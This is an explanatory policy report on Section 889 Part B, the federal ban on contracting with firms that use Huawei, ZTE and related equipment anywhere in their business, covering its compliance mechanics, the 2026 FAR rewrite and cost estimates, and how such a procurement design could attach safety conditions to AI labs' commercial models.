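# Procurement bans that reach a contractor's whole business: Section 889 Part B and its possible use for AI safety

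## How can a rule about government purchases reach a firm's private business?

Section 889 of a 2018 United States defense law restricts federal purchases and contracts involving telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It has two main prohibitions. Part A, in force since August 13, 2019, bars federal agencies from buying the equipment or anything that depends on it. Part B, in force since August 13, 2020, bars agencies from contracting with any firm that uses the equipment, even if only in work for private customers.

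Under Part B, the federal government refuses to buy from companies that use certain equipment, such as Huawei routers, so a company that wants federal contracts has to change what it uses in its private business too. A company that never sells to the federal government can legally keep its Huawei routers. The same method could in principle attach safety requirements to the artificial intelligence (AI) models that a company sells to everyone.

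### How the US government buys

The US government is the largest buyer of goods and services in the world. In fiscal year 2023, contracting totaled $456.0 billion at the Defense Department and $303.2 billion at other agencies, according to *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2024), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

A purchase usually begins when an agency identifies what it needs and posts a solicitation, a public request for offers, on SAM.gov. Companies registered with the government submit offers, which agency staff evaluate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes. The firm that signs the contract is the prime contractor. It may hire subcontractors, whose agreements are with the prime contractor, not the government.

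The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, is the common rulebook for most of this buying. Civilian and defense agencies once had separate rules, and in 1972 a commission created by Congress complained of "a burdensome mass and maze" of regulations. The single FAR took effect in 1984. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA amend it together through the FAR Council. Much of the text covers procedure, such as how to hold a fair competition, but one of its four standards for the purchasing system is fulfilling public policy objectives. Congress has used purchasing to pursue such objectives since at least 1933, when it passed the Buy American Act.

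The FAR sets rules for officials, and a firm takes on duties only when it signs a contract that contains the relevant clause. After Congress passed Section 889, the three agencies wrote it into the FAR through four rules, issued between August 2019 and August 2020 and listed on the government page *Section 889 Policies*. Contracting officers then put the new clauses into solicitations and contracts. If an officer leaves out a clause that the FAR requires, a court may read it into the contract anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service. Amendments generally apply only to contracts that agencies award afterwards, so a new rule reaches contractors gradually. Some federal deals fall outside the FAR, including grants and "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that the Defense Department and several other agencies may use for research and prototypes.

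Before an award, a bidder also has to make representations, formal statements of fact about itself or its offer. These cover subjects ranging from company size to compliance with environmental rules. Under the interim rule for Part B, published in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020), an inaccurate representation is a breach of contract that can lead to termination and financial consequences. Representations are important for rules that cover a supplier's whole business because an agency can inspect the goods it receives but has no comparable view of the supplier's other offices, so it has to rely largely on what the supplier declares.

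Some clauses also flow down, meaning the prime contractor must put the same term into its subcontracts. Only the prime contractor, not the government, can enforce such a term directly against a subcontractor.

Many purchasing rules originate in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill, which sets policy and authorizes programs but does not provide the money. Congress has passed the act for 65 fiscal years in a row, through fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*. Because it passes so reliably, members of Congress use it to carry legislation that has little to do with the armed forces, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages. Votes on the bill can still be close. The House approved its version of the fiscal 2027 bill by only 216 votes to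 212 in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

### Four degrees of reach

Purchasing rules differ in how far they extend into a supplier's affairs. Suppose that a building maintenance company has a contract to look after a federal courthouse. A rule might apply to any of the following:

1. What the firm sells to the government. The company may not install Hikvision security cameras in the courthouse, though it may install them for a private landlord. Part A is a rule of this degree.
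2. What the firm uses to perform the contract. The company inspects the courthouse roof with a drone. The government never receives the drone, but the American Security Drone Act bars contractors from flying drones from certain foreign suppliers in federal contract work. The act leaves the company free to fly the same drone over the landlord's roof at the landlord's expense.
3. What the firm uses anywhere. The company's own warehouse in another country has a security system that depends on Huawei components. No government work happens there. Part B can still cost the company the courthouse contract.
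4. Whom the firm deals with. The company has business operations in Sudan, or takes part in certain transactions related to Iran. Bidders for federal contracts have to make representations about both, whatever equipment they own.

Rules of the first two degrees are contract-limited rules, which govern only what a firm sells to the government or uses to perform the contract. Rules of the third and fourth degrees are enterprise-wide prohibitions, which make a firm ineligible because of what it does anywhere in its business.

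The practical difference lies in whether the firm can comply by keeping two sets of things. Under a contract-limited rule, the maintenance company can hold one stock of cameras for federal buildings and another for everyone else, and its private customers will notice nothing. Under an enterprise-wide prohibition a second stock is no help, because the existence of the first is the problem. The company has to give up the equipment or the relationship everywhere, or else give up the federal contract. (It might also try to split itself into separate legal entities, and how far that works depends on how the rule defines the firm.)

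These rules are currently in several parts of the FAR. In June 2026, as part of a wider overhaul of the regulation, the FAR Council proposed gathering many of them into one part. The proposal would keep the distinction between providing the covered Chinese equipment and using it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026). The overhaul was still under way in October, when Ross Nodurft, writing in FedScoop, urged companies to take part (*The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology*, 2026).

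### Where Section 889 came from

Huawei was the main target. Ren Zhengfei, a former member of the engineer corps of China's People's Liberation Army, founded the company in 1987, and it grew into the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021) traces more than a decade of American suspicion. In 2007 Huawei and the investment firm Bain Capital tried to buy into 3Com, an American company that supplied cybersecurity systems to the US military. Bain withdrew when a federal review committee made clear that it would recommend blocking the deal. In 2010 the carrier Sprint excluded Huawei and ZTE from a multibillion-dollar equipment contract at the urging of officials and members of Congress.

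The House intelligence committee published an investigation of Huawei and ZTE in October 2012. It concluded that the companies had not supplied enough evidence to satisfy a fair inquiry, but conceded that this alone did not prove wrongdoing. It recommended that government systems and government contractors exclude the companies' equipment, according to The Fonecast's *US report warns about working with Huawei and ZTE* (2012). Telecoms.com's *US committee warns operators not to trust ZTE and Huawei* reports that the committee also encouraged private network operators to look for other vendors. So the idea that a contractor's own equipment was a proper concern of the government was circulating six years before Part B, though only as advice.

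The fear was that Chinese authorities could compel the companies to hand over information or to build secret access points, known as back doors, into foreign networks. Huawei denies that it creates back doors for the Chinese government. Independent analysts disagreed about how secure its products were when Mulligan and Linebaugh reviewed the dispute in 2021. The case for Section 889 therefore rested less on proven espionage than on a judgment that Chinese authorities could give the companies orders.

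Congress moved from advice to narrow limits on federal spending, and then to Section 889. According to the negotiators' explanation, which appears with the text of the law in Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, the House bill named all five companies and the Senate bill named only Huawei and ZTE, but both would have stopped agencies from contracting with firms that used the equipment. Part B's long reach therefore came from both chambers, not from agencies' later interpretation of the statute. The final law names the five companies with their subsidiaries and affiliates, and lets the Secretary of Defense add producers with ties to the Chinese government.

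Under Part A of Section 889, an agency may not "procure or obtain" equipment, systems or services that depend on the covered equipment. Under Part B, it may not enter into a contract with "an entity that uses" them, which moves the test from the product to the supplier. For example, a consulting firm might sell an agency only written advice but run its head office on Huawei switches. Part A would not block the contract, because the firm's reports contain no covered equipment, but Part B would, because the firm itself uses it. The FAR Council's rule expressly applies the ban whether or not the use is related to federal work, which is why Part B belongs to the third degree of reach.

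Before the ban took effect, the defense industry association NDIA warned in *What is Section 889?* that a contractor could become ineligible because its internet provider ran Huawei equipment, or because of security cameras it used only outside the United States. Part B covers the prime contractor's whole business but doesn't extend to its subcontractors, because the prime contractor is the only firm with which an agency "enters into a contract". Part A follows a product along its whole supply chain and applies to subcontractors at every level.

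The agencies gave two security reasons in the Federal Register for extending the ban beyond what the government buys. Spies could take sensitive data from a contractor's systems, and an attack that disrupted those systems could also disrupt the agencies that rely on the contractor. Either could happen through equipment that isn't used for federal work, since an intruder who enters through the head office may be able to reach government files. This is a good argument for banning equipment on a shared company network, but a rather weak one for banning an unconnected camera in a distant warehouse.

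The agencies also argued that contractors may not consider the public's broad national security interests when they make decisions, and that the rule would ensure that they did. On this reasoning, the government uses its purchasing to correct private decisions whose harms fall on other people, as well as to protect what it buys.

### Why the design interests people concerned with AI

That last argument applies readily to AI. Here, an AI lab is a company that develops large general-purpose AI models and sells access to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its commercial models are those it offers to private customers, not versions it builds or configures for the government. An AI safety condition is a government requirement about how a lab tests, secures, monitors or releases a model, meant to prevent serious harm. For example, the government could require a lab to test, before release,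 whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It could also set a standard for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, against theft.

Federal agencies buy from the same labs that sell to the public, so Congress could use a purchasing rule to require that every model an agency buys pass the biological weapons test. That rule would be contract-limited, and a lab could satisfy it with a separate government version. The lab could add filters or further training to that version, test it alone, and leave the commercial model unchanged, which is easy to do with software. Most of the danger would remain, because it comes mainly from the much larger number of people who can use the commercial model, not from civil servants.

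Some conditions are harder than others to confine to government work. If the government version and the commercial model share most of their weights, a lab that must guard the first against theft has a strong reason to guard the second just as well. A security rule limited to the contract could therefore improve practice across the company. Conditions on filters, user monitoring or the timing of a public release do not naturally carry over to commercial models, so a rule would have to cover those models expressly.

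An enterprise-wide prohibition could reach a lab's private business by making the lab ineligible for federal contracts unless its commercial models also met the condition. Such a rule would be as broad as Part B, but it would apply to products that a lab makes and releases to others, whereas Part B applies to equipment that a contractor uses. Congress could also follow Part B more closely and exclude every contractor, from aircraft makers to cleaning firms, that used a non-compliant model anywhere in its business, which would put pressure on labs through their customers.

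## What exactly does Part B forbid, and how does a firm comply?

Part B bars federal agencies from entering into, extending, or renewing a contract with "an entity that ..." covered equipment, such as certain routers and cameras. The ban applies only if the covered equipment is "a substantial or essential component of any system" or critical technology within a system.

### The words of the ban

Part B applies when an agency signs a new contract or extends or renews an old one, so it doesn't cancel contracts that are already running. The July 2020 interim rule in the Federal Register therefore required contracting officers to add the clause whenever they exercised an option to extend a contract. Officers also had to amend standing agreements, which let agencies order goods as needed, before placing any further orders. A contractor with a five-year deal and yearly options would become subject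 to the ban at its next option date, not on August 13, 2020.

The word "uses" appears twice in Part B's prohibition. A law firm that has never bought anything from Huawei may rent its telephone service from a company whose exchange runs on Huawei switches. Part B can apply to the law firm because it uses a service that uses those switches. The interim rule does not define "use", which left companies unsure whether selling or repairing a device counted as using it.

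What counts as covered equipment depends on the producer. Telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE counts whatever its purpose. Video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua counts only when its purpose is public safety, the security of government facilities, the physical surveillance of critical infrastructure or "other national security purposes". Services that the companies provide, or that use their equipment, also count. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal to rewrite the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), keeps this definition with one addition. A Hikvision camera above the door of a private warehouse may fall outside the listed purposes, but "other national security purposes" is open-ended and the proposal doesn't define it.

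A substantial or essential component is one that a piece of equipment, a system or a service needs to function or perform properly. This test is broader than it may seem, because the component can belong to "any system", however small. For example, a camera is essential to the surveillance system in a law firm's building, even though it is hardly essential to the firm's work.

Critical technology is a separate ground for the ban, and its current definition comes from a 2018 law on foreign investment. Wiley Rein's alert *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the definition refers to export-control laws covering a limited set of advanced technologies, such as AI and quantum computing. The statute joins the two grounds with "or", so covered equipment that qualifies as critical technology can trigger the ban even if the system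 would work without it.

### The two exceptions

Section 889 has two exceptions. One allows an agency to buy a service that connects to another company's facilities, and the statute gives backhaul, roaming and interconnection as examples. Backhaul links the core of a network to the smaller networks at its edge, for example by connecting a cell tower to the main telephone network. Roaming is the service a phone gets from another company's network when it can't reach its own. Interconnection lets one network hand traffic to another, so that customers of different telephone companies can call each other.

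Without this exception, an agency might have had trouble buying any telephone service, because even a carrier with no Huawei equipment has to pass calls to foreign carriers that may use it.

The FAR Council concluded in 2020 that the exception applies only when the government buys the service, not when a contractor buys it for its own use, because the statute refers to an agency "procuring with an entity to provide a service". An agency may buy mobile service from a carrier whose customers roam onto a Huawei network abroad, but an engineering firm that buys the same service for its own staff can't rely on the exception when it bids for a bridge inspection contract. In a similar example from the Federal Register, the government may not contract, without a waiver, with a firm that uses covered equipment to obtain backhaul from its internet provider. This reading makes the ban much harder to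 comply with, because a company can replace its own routers but has little influence over the equipment in other companies' networks.

The other exception covers telecommunications equipment that can't route or redirect users' data traffic or permit visibility into the data it handles. A Huawei power unit that only supplies electricity to a transmitter would be an example. The exception reflects the law's concern with spying, since a device that can neither divert data nor read it is of little use to a spy. Such a device might still be useful for sabotage. In the FAR text, the equipment "cannot route or redirect" traffic "or cannot permit visibility" into it, which leaves unclear whether the equipment must lack both abilities or only one.

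### Which companies and which purchases

The "entity" in Part B is the company that signs the contract. Its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies are separate entities, so their use of banned equipment doesn't disqualify it.

In July 2020 the FAR Council announced that it might extend the ban, by August 13, 2021, to a bidder's parents, subsidiaries and other affiliates that were "domestic concerns". It asked companies how the extension would affect their ability to comply. The deadline passed without a change. The June 2026 proposal in the Federal Register lists two interim rules for Part B, from July and August 2020, and no final rule. Its new Part B text binds only "the Contractor". The same proposal words another duty more broadly, and would require a bidder to certify certain facts about dealings with Iran for itself and for any person it owns or controls.

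Equipment from any subsidiary or affiliate of Huawei is covered equipment, but a contractor's own affiliates may still use it. A corporate group can therefore put its federal business into one company, clear that company of covered equipment and leave the rest of the group alone. This works only if the companies are separate in practice as well as on paper, because a contractor that runs on its parent's computer network uses whatever equipment that network depends on.

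Part B doesn't flow down to subcontractors, since the agency has no contract with them and the clause requires the prime contractor to pass on only the Part A prohibition. But a subcontractor's equipment still matters if the prime contractor uses it. For example, if a builder connects its site office to a wireless network that a subcontractor provides using Huawei equipment, the builder is using covered equipment. Under the interim rule, the builder should consider such relationships when it checks for compliance.

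The ban covers very few companies per contract but almost every kind of purchase. Federal law normally exempts small purchases and commercial goods from new procurement statutes, unless officials determine in writing that the exemption would not be in the government's best interest. The FAR Council made that determination for small purchases and commercial items, and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy made it for off-the-shelf goods, which are products the government buys in the same form as the public. Their reason was that the risk comes from the supplier's use of the equipment, so a low price or an ordinary product doesn't reduce it. Part B applies even to micro-purchases, the smallest category of federal buying, so it covers a shop that sells an agency a box of printer paper.

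### From the first search to the last report

Before it bids, a firm has to find out whether it uses covered equipment. The FAR requires a "reasonable inquiry", a search for any information the firm already has about who produced or provided the covered equipment it uses. The FAR Council mainly meant documents and other records, so a firm would look through material such as purchase orders, equipment lists and service contracts. It doesn't need an internal or third-party audit. The firm also has to check SAM.gov for companies that the government has excluded in connection with covered equipment.

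If the inquiry reveals no use, the firm may state that there is none. In practice this makes the rule something closer to a ban on known use, although the statute has no exception for ignorance. A small business could hardly comply otherwise, because it can't open every device in the building and trace the parts. But a company with a thorough inventory will discover more than one with poor records, and may lose a contract because of it. The standard is also of limited help in finding banned equipment sold under another company's brand, since an invoice may show only that brand.

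The firm then makes its representation. When Part B took effect, bidders had to do this with every offer because the government had not yet updated SAM.gov to accept a yearly answer. The yearly form, the FAR's *52.204-26 Covered Telecommunications Equipment or Services-Representation* (2020), followed that October. On it, a firm states whether it "does" or "does not" provide covered equipment to the government and, after a reasonable inquiry, whether it "does" or "does not" use covered equipment or anything that uses covered equipment. A firm that answers "does not" about use can skip that question in its individual offers for the year.

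Read literally, the question about use is broader than the ban. It includes any use of covered equipment, even if the equipment is not a substantial or essential component or an exception applies. A careful firm may therefore answer "does" because of equipment that Part B allows, then explain the details.

The firm gives its explanation in a longer form, FAR 52.204-24, which it completes for each offer. For equipment, the firm must identify the company that produced it, state whether that company was the original manufacturer or a distributor, and give the brand, model number and a description. It also explains how it proposes to use the equipment and why that use might be permissible. If a service involves maintaining an item, the firm describes the item. For other services, it gives the government's code for that type of service and explains the use.

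If a bidder answers "does not", the contracting officer may rely on that answer unless there is a reason to question it. If the bidder answers "does", the officer follows the agency's procedures. If the equipment falls within the ban and no exception applies, the agency can seek a waiver or give the contract to a bidder that doesn't need one. The FAR Council expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks, so an agency in a hurry has a reason to choose the other bidder.

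The duty continues after the award. If a contractor discovers covered equipment during the contract, or a supplier tells it about some, FAR 52.204-25 requires it to report the equipment within one business day. The report must include the contract number, the supplier, the brand and model, and any readily available information about measures to reduce the risk. Within ten business days of that report, the contractor must send any further information about those measures and describe what it had done to prevent the use and what it will do to prevent another.

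### A worked example

Suppose a software company in Virginia wants to sell a records program to a federal agency. The program contains no covered equipment, so Part A does not block the sale. The company has a Hikvision camera in the lobby of its leased building, an office abroad whose network runs on Huawei routers, and a sister company that uses ZTE equipment.

The office abroad is the clearest violation because it belongs to the same legal entity as the headquarters and the routers are essential to its network. It does not matter where the office is or that nobody there will work on the federal contract.

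The answer would be less obvious if the office had routers from another maker but bought its internet connection from a local provider that relied on Huawei. The company would be using a service that uses covered equipment, and under the FAR Council's 2020 reading the backhaul exception would not apply. The company could still answer "does not" if a reasonable inquiry revealed nothing about the provider's equipment. If it did know, it might have no other provider available. The FAR Council recognized this problem in the Federal Register, where it asked what companies do in countries without alternatives and mentioned relocating a building as a possible cost.

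The lobby camera is harder to judge. If the company's receptionist watches the feed, or its managers can view recordings, the company is using the camera. If the landlord alone owns and operates it, the company can argue that the landlord is the only user. That argument is risky, because the FAR Council's questions to industry in 2020 gave landlords as an example of separate entities that provide systems a contractor uses "within meaning of the statute".

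The company's better argument is probably that the definition covers Hikvision equipment only for certain listed purposes. The lobby of a private office building is not a government facility or, usually, critical infrastructure. The exception for equipment that can't route or reveal data fits poorly, because it refers to telecommunications equipment and the camera is video surveillance equipment. Since a camera costs much less than a dispute about a false statement, a cautious company would ask the landlord to replace it, or would disclose it and explain the argument about its purpose.

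The sister company's ZTE equipment doesn't count, because the sister company won't be signing the contract. It would have counted under the extension the FAR Council considered in 2020, if the sister company was a domestic concern. It would also count today if the sister company ran the software company's telephone system on that equipment, because the software company would then be using it.

The software company can most simply comply by replacing the routers before it bids. The representation is about present use, so the company may then answer "does not" as far as the routers are concerned. The company could instead move the foreign office into a separate subsidiary, as long as the parent stopped using the office's network itself. If it bids with the routers in place, it has to disclose them, and the agency can't award it the contract without a waiver.

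### The June 2026 proposal

On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council published FAR Case 2026-001, a proposed rule that would replace the current Part B provisions. It is part of the overhaul of the FAR that President Trump ordered in April 2025. According to its preamble, the official explanation before the legal text, many commenters on the interim rules wanted clearer definitions, and several objected to the burden. The main changes are as follows.

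| Subject | Rule in force since 2020 | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical technology | Sensitive technology under a 2018 law that refers to export controls | Technology without which a system cannot adequately operate or function |
| Equipment "produced" by a named company | No definition | Covers manufacturing, design, development and licensed intellectual property |
| Statement of compliance | Yearly answer on SAM.gov, with details in each offer if the answer is "does" | Made by submitting an offer, unless the firm discloses a problem |
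| Report of a discovery | Within one business day, with a follow-up within ten more | Within 72 hours, with a further report if missing information comes to light |
| Contractor's own use of backhaul, roaming and interconnection services | No exception | Exception applies |

The change to backhaul, roaming and interconnection could be the most valuable for contractors with offices or travelers abroad. The preamble mentions only added "clarity" about the exceptions, but the proposed clause would let the contractor itself use a service that connects to a third party's facilities. That would reverse the Council's 2020 position, although Congress has not changed the sentence the Council is interpreting. In the worked example, the software company could probably keep the foreign internet provider that relies on Huawei, but would still have to remove Huawei routers of its own.

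The proposal would also settle part of the uncertainty about "use". Commercial sales, maintenance, testing services, warranty services and an employee's use of personal equipment would not "individually" count as use of covered equipment. An electronics retailer could sell Hikvision cameras to households and still supply laptops to an agency, and a contractor's employees could use their own Huawei phones. The word "individually" leaves some doubt about whether a company that does several of these things together would count as using covered equipment.

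The proposed exclusion of commercial sales would confirm that a contractor can sell covered equipment to all its private customers and remain eligible for federal work, so long as it doesn't use the equipment itself. An AI rule modeled on Part B that copied this exclusion would not cover a lab's sales of a commercial model. To cover them, the drafters would have to include sales expressly.

Under the new definition, critical technology would mean almost the same as an essential component, because both would depend on whether the system works without the item. Covered equipment that contains export-controlled technology but has no necessary function would no longer trigger the ban. The proposal would also narrow what counts as a substantial or essential component by excluding any component used only for an "ancillary function".

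The definition of "produced" could instead widen the ban. Huawei licenses patents to other makers of phones and network equipment. If equipment counts as Huawei's whenever it contains intellectual property licensed from Huawei, the ban could cover products from companies that Congress never named. The FAR Council may have meant something narrower, such as equipment that another factory builds to a Huawei design, but the proposed text doesn't make that clear.

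The new form of representation would save paperwork but make mistakes easier. A bidder would no longer choose between "does" and "does not". By submitting an offer, it would represent that it had made a reasonable inquiry and used no covered equipment, except what it disclosed or what a waiver covered. Even a company that had never heard of Part B would make that representation by bidding. The standard of inquiry would stay much the same, with no audit required, and would apply to all the security bans in the new clause. The FAR Council chose a reporting time of 72 hours to match a 2022 law on cyber incidents and Defense Department rules.

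The 2020 clause restricts which contracts an agency may enter into, whereas the proposed clause in the Federal Register says that the contractor "cannot use" covered equipment. The preamble does not explain this change. Under the new wording, a company that installed a Huawei router halfway through a contract would appear to breach that contract, as well as become ineligible for the next one. The Council writes that its plain-language edits are not intended to change existing requirements, so the difference may be unintentional.

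The comment period ended on July 23, 2026, but the text is still a proposal. The FAR Council issued a second set of proposals in September, covering other parts of the regulation, and planned a final set after that. Until the formal rules are ready, agencies can use "class deviations", temporary texts that replace parts of the FAR. The deviation for security rules had already gathered many of the bans into one place, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain*. A bidder may therefore find Part B in a consolidated clause instead of under the 2020 numbers, and has to check the wording in its own solicitation.

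## What has Part B cost, and is it enforced?

In July 2020 the FAR Council estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in every later year. In May 2026 federal agencies estimated that the paperwork for Parts A and B takes 1.84 million hours a year, worth about $175 million at the hourly rate the Council used in 2020. The ban barely changed between the two estimates. Most of the difference comes from how often a firm must declare that it complies. Neither figure includes the cost of finding and replacing covered equipment.

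### The 2020 estimate

The Council estimated the cost by multiplying hours of work by an hourly rate and a number of firms. The rate was $94.76, twice the hourly pay of a fairly senior federal employee, to allow for overhead and benefits. For the number of firms, the Council used either the 387,967 vendors registered on SAM.gov in February 2020 or the 102,792 firms that won federal contracts in an average year. The calculation in the Federal Register had five parts.

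| Task | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the form that goes with each bid (FAR 52.204-24) | 20 hours × $94.76 × 387,967 vendors | $735 million |
| Reading the contract clause (FAR 52.204-25) | 8 hours × $94.76 × 102,792 awardees | $78 million |
| Training staff | 4 hours × $94.76 × 387,967 vendors | $147 million |
| Completing the form for every bid | 3 hours × $94.76 × 102,792 awardees × 378 responses | $11 billion |
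| Reporting equipment discovered during a contract | 3 hours × $94.76 × 5,140 awardees × 5 reports | $7.3 million |

Completing the form for every bid makes up about 92 percent of the total cost. Without it, the first year would have cost roughly $970 million.

The Council arrived at 378 responses per firm by dividing the 38.9 million contract awards that agencies made each year by the number of firms that received them. At three hours per response, the average awardee would have spent 1,134 hours a year on this one statement, more than half of a full-time employee's year, at a cost of about $107,000. Nearly three quarters of the awardees were small businesses. The $11 billion estimate is probably far too high, though. The three hours included time to review the ban and research where a product came from, and a company that has checked its offices once and found no Huawei equipment doesn't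 need to repeat that work for its next bid.

However, the Council's choice to count awards instead of bids lowered the figure, because it left out every losing bid. In its second Part B rule, published in the Federal Register (2020) six weeks later, the Council assumed three offers for each award.

The July rule required the form with every offer, from established contractors as well as new ones, but the Council's estimate for later years assumed that only new contractors, whose number it put at 20,623, would have to complete it. If the procedure had stayed the same, the Council's other assumptions would have put the cost at another $11 billion in the second year, not the $2.2 billion it gave for the forms.

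The Council estimated the government's own costs at a further $11 billion in the first year, because it assumed that officials would take as long to review each form as firms took to complete it. It later allowed five minutes for checking a yearly answer. It put the present value of the public's costs at $89 billion, projecting them indefinitely and discounting them at 3 percent a year. The Council acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" in all these estimates.

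### Costs without an estimate

The Council didn't estimate what it would cost firms to search for covered equipment. It expected them to set up some way of tracking equipment across the company, but it had no reliable data on how they would carry out a reasonable inquiry or what that would cost. It also didn't estimate the cost of removing and replacing equipment, because it didn't know how much was in use, what replacements would cost or how many firms would receive waivers.

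For a contractor with an office abroad that runs on Huawei routers, the $12 billion includes the hours managers spend reading the rule and completing the form, but not the days engineers spend tracing the network, the price of new routers or any business the office loses during the change. Paperwork may be almost the whole cost of Part B for a firm with no covered equipment and a minor expense for a firm with a lot of it, so an average cost per contractor hides the difference between them.

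The Council had few figures on exposure. One came from the Rural Wireless Association, a trade group, which estimated that at least a quarter of its carriers would be affected. In 2020 the Council asked firms for data on the full cost of replacement and warned that better information "could very likely increase" its own estimate. There is little public evidence of what contractors then spent.

The figures for waivers were guesses. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA prepared their *Supporting Statement for Information Collection* in late 2020 to justify the paperwork. They assumed that firms would request 20,000 waivers a year, and that each request would take the firm 160 hours and the government 320 hours. The combined cost to firms and the government would be about $910 million a year, which the $12 billion doesn't include. The agencies conceded that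 "there is no data for the basis of these estimates".

The Council put no dollar value on the benefits either. It described the threat from Chinese espionage at length but did not estimate how many intrusions the ban would prevent or how much they would have cost. It called the government's costs "justified in light of the compelling national security objective". Congress had already mandated the ban, so the agencies could not have declined to apply it because of the expense. Still, the 2020 analysis does not show whether the ban's benefits exceeded its costs.

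### From every bid to once a year

The Council estimated that the yearly form on SAM.gov would take each registered vendor one hour, at a total cost of $36.8 million a year. Vendors that answer "does not" on the form can skip the question in individual bids. The Council had no data on how many would give that answer, and assumed that only 20 percent would in the first year.

The table shows how the agencies' paperwork estimates have changed since then. The cost column uses the 2020 hourly rate in every row. The totals cover forms, reports and, in 2020, waiver requests. They exclude the time firms spend reading the rule or training staff, which is why the July 2020 figure differs from the $12 billion.

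| Date of estimate | Rules covered | Hours a year | Cost at $94.76 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Part B, with a form for every bid | 119.8 million | $11.4 billion |
| December 2020 | Part B, with the yearly form added | 96.9 million | $9.2 billion |
| September 2023 | Part A and Part B | 1.84 million | $174 million |
| May 2026 | Part A and Part B | 1.84 million | $175 million |
| June 2026 proposal | Section 889 and several other security rules | 0.21 million | $20 million |

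The estimate fell by 98 percent between December 2020 and the notice in the Federal Register (2023), even though the later figure includes Part A. The agencies gave no reason, but the drop seems to reflect fewer expected filings. They expected 905,213 responses from 902,777 firms, or almost exactly one each, which means they now assumed that nearly every firm would answer "does not" once a year and file nothing more. The earlier 20 percent assumption had been much too cautious, and the requirement that every firm submit the form with each bid had lasted less than three months.

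The agencies received four comments on their first paperwork notice in 2020, none of which addressed the accuracy of the estimated hours. They received no comments on the notice they published in June 2023.

The May 2026 Federal Register notice has nearly the same total, with 987,978 respondents, 990,206 responses and 1,844,850 hours. That is about 1.9 hours per firm, or about $177 at the 2020 rate. Wages have risen since 2020, so the present cost is somewhat higher, but still a tiny fraction of the original estimate.

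A month later the FAR Council estimated that paperwork under its proposed rewrite of the regulation would take 19,894 respondents only 213,987 hours. According to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001*, this total covers Section 889 together with several other subjects, including the ban on software from the Russian company Kaspersky, government orders that exclude particular suppliers, and the handling of sensitive but unclassified information. The total is therefore an upper limit on the Council's estimate for Section 889 alone.

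The Council didn't explain this drop either. It probably occurs because submitting an offer would replace the yearly form, leaving far fewer filings to count. The search for covered equipment would take as long as before.

These estimates matter to anyone designing a similar rule, because the reach of Part B was the same in 2023 as in August 2020. A ban that covers a contractor's whole business can be cheap to administer if firms declare their compliance once a year, but the cost of complying depends on what they have to change. An AI safety condition could use the same kind of declaration, and the main expense would then be the testing or security work that the condition required.

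### The prediction that firms would leave

The Council expected Part B to raise the prices that agencies pay, because contractors would pass on some of their compliance costs and because some would leave the federal market, reducing competition. It thought sellers of commercial products and services were the most likely to leave, and saw a particular risk in "areas of high technological innovation such as digital services". The Defense Department and GSA had spent several years trying to recruit technology firms that didn't normally work for the government, and the Council warned that the rule could discourage those firms.

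The reasoning was that in some industries the government accounts for a small share of sales. A company that earns 2 percent of its revenue from agencies may give up that revenue rather than trace equipment in every office. If all the suppliers of some product made the same choice, agencies would have nobody to buy it from. The Council listed the resulting inability to meet "some mission needs" among the rule's expected costs.

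There is little public evidence on whether firms left federal contracting because of Part B. The number of respondents listed in the paperwork notices rose from 902,777 in 2023 to 987,978 in 2026, which weakly suggests that there was no general exodus. But the agencies don't explain how they count respondents, and a company can stay registered without bidding. The total could also have risen while technology firms left, which was the Council's main worry. A better test would be whether firms that had a lot of covered equipment in 2020 were less likely to keep bidding than similar firms that had none.

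### Penalties for a false answer

A firm that makes a false representation risks both termination for breach of contract and liability under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a firm that knowingly makes a false claim for payment or a false statement that matters to such a claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Contractors raised the fear of liability under the Act when the FAR Council met with industry before the ban took effect. *Mind Your Due Diligence*, an article by Kim in the Public Contract Law Journal, later called Section 889 "an emerging minefield" of violations.

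"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A company that made a reasonable inquiry, found nothing and answered "does not" would have a good defense if a Huawei router was later found in its offices. A company whose own purchase orders listed the router would have a much weaker one.

The government might have trouble proving its losses in a Part B case. If a consulting firm delivers a sound report, the report isn't obviously worth less because the firm had a banned router in another country. The government could argue that it would never have signed the contract had it known, and should therefore recover everything it paid. A dispute under Part A is simpler, because the agency has received a product it was forbidden to buy.

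Public settlements over Section 889 representations are hard to find. Contractors may be answering truthfully, or false answers may be going undetected. Some cases may also be hidden because whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act begin under seal.

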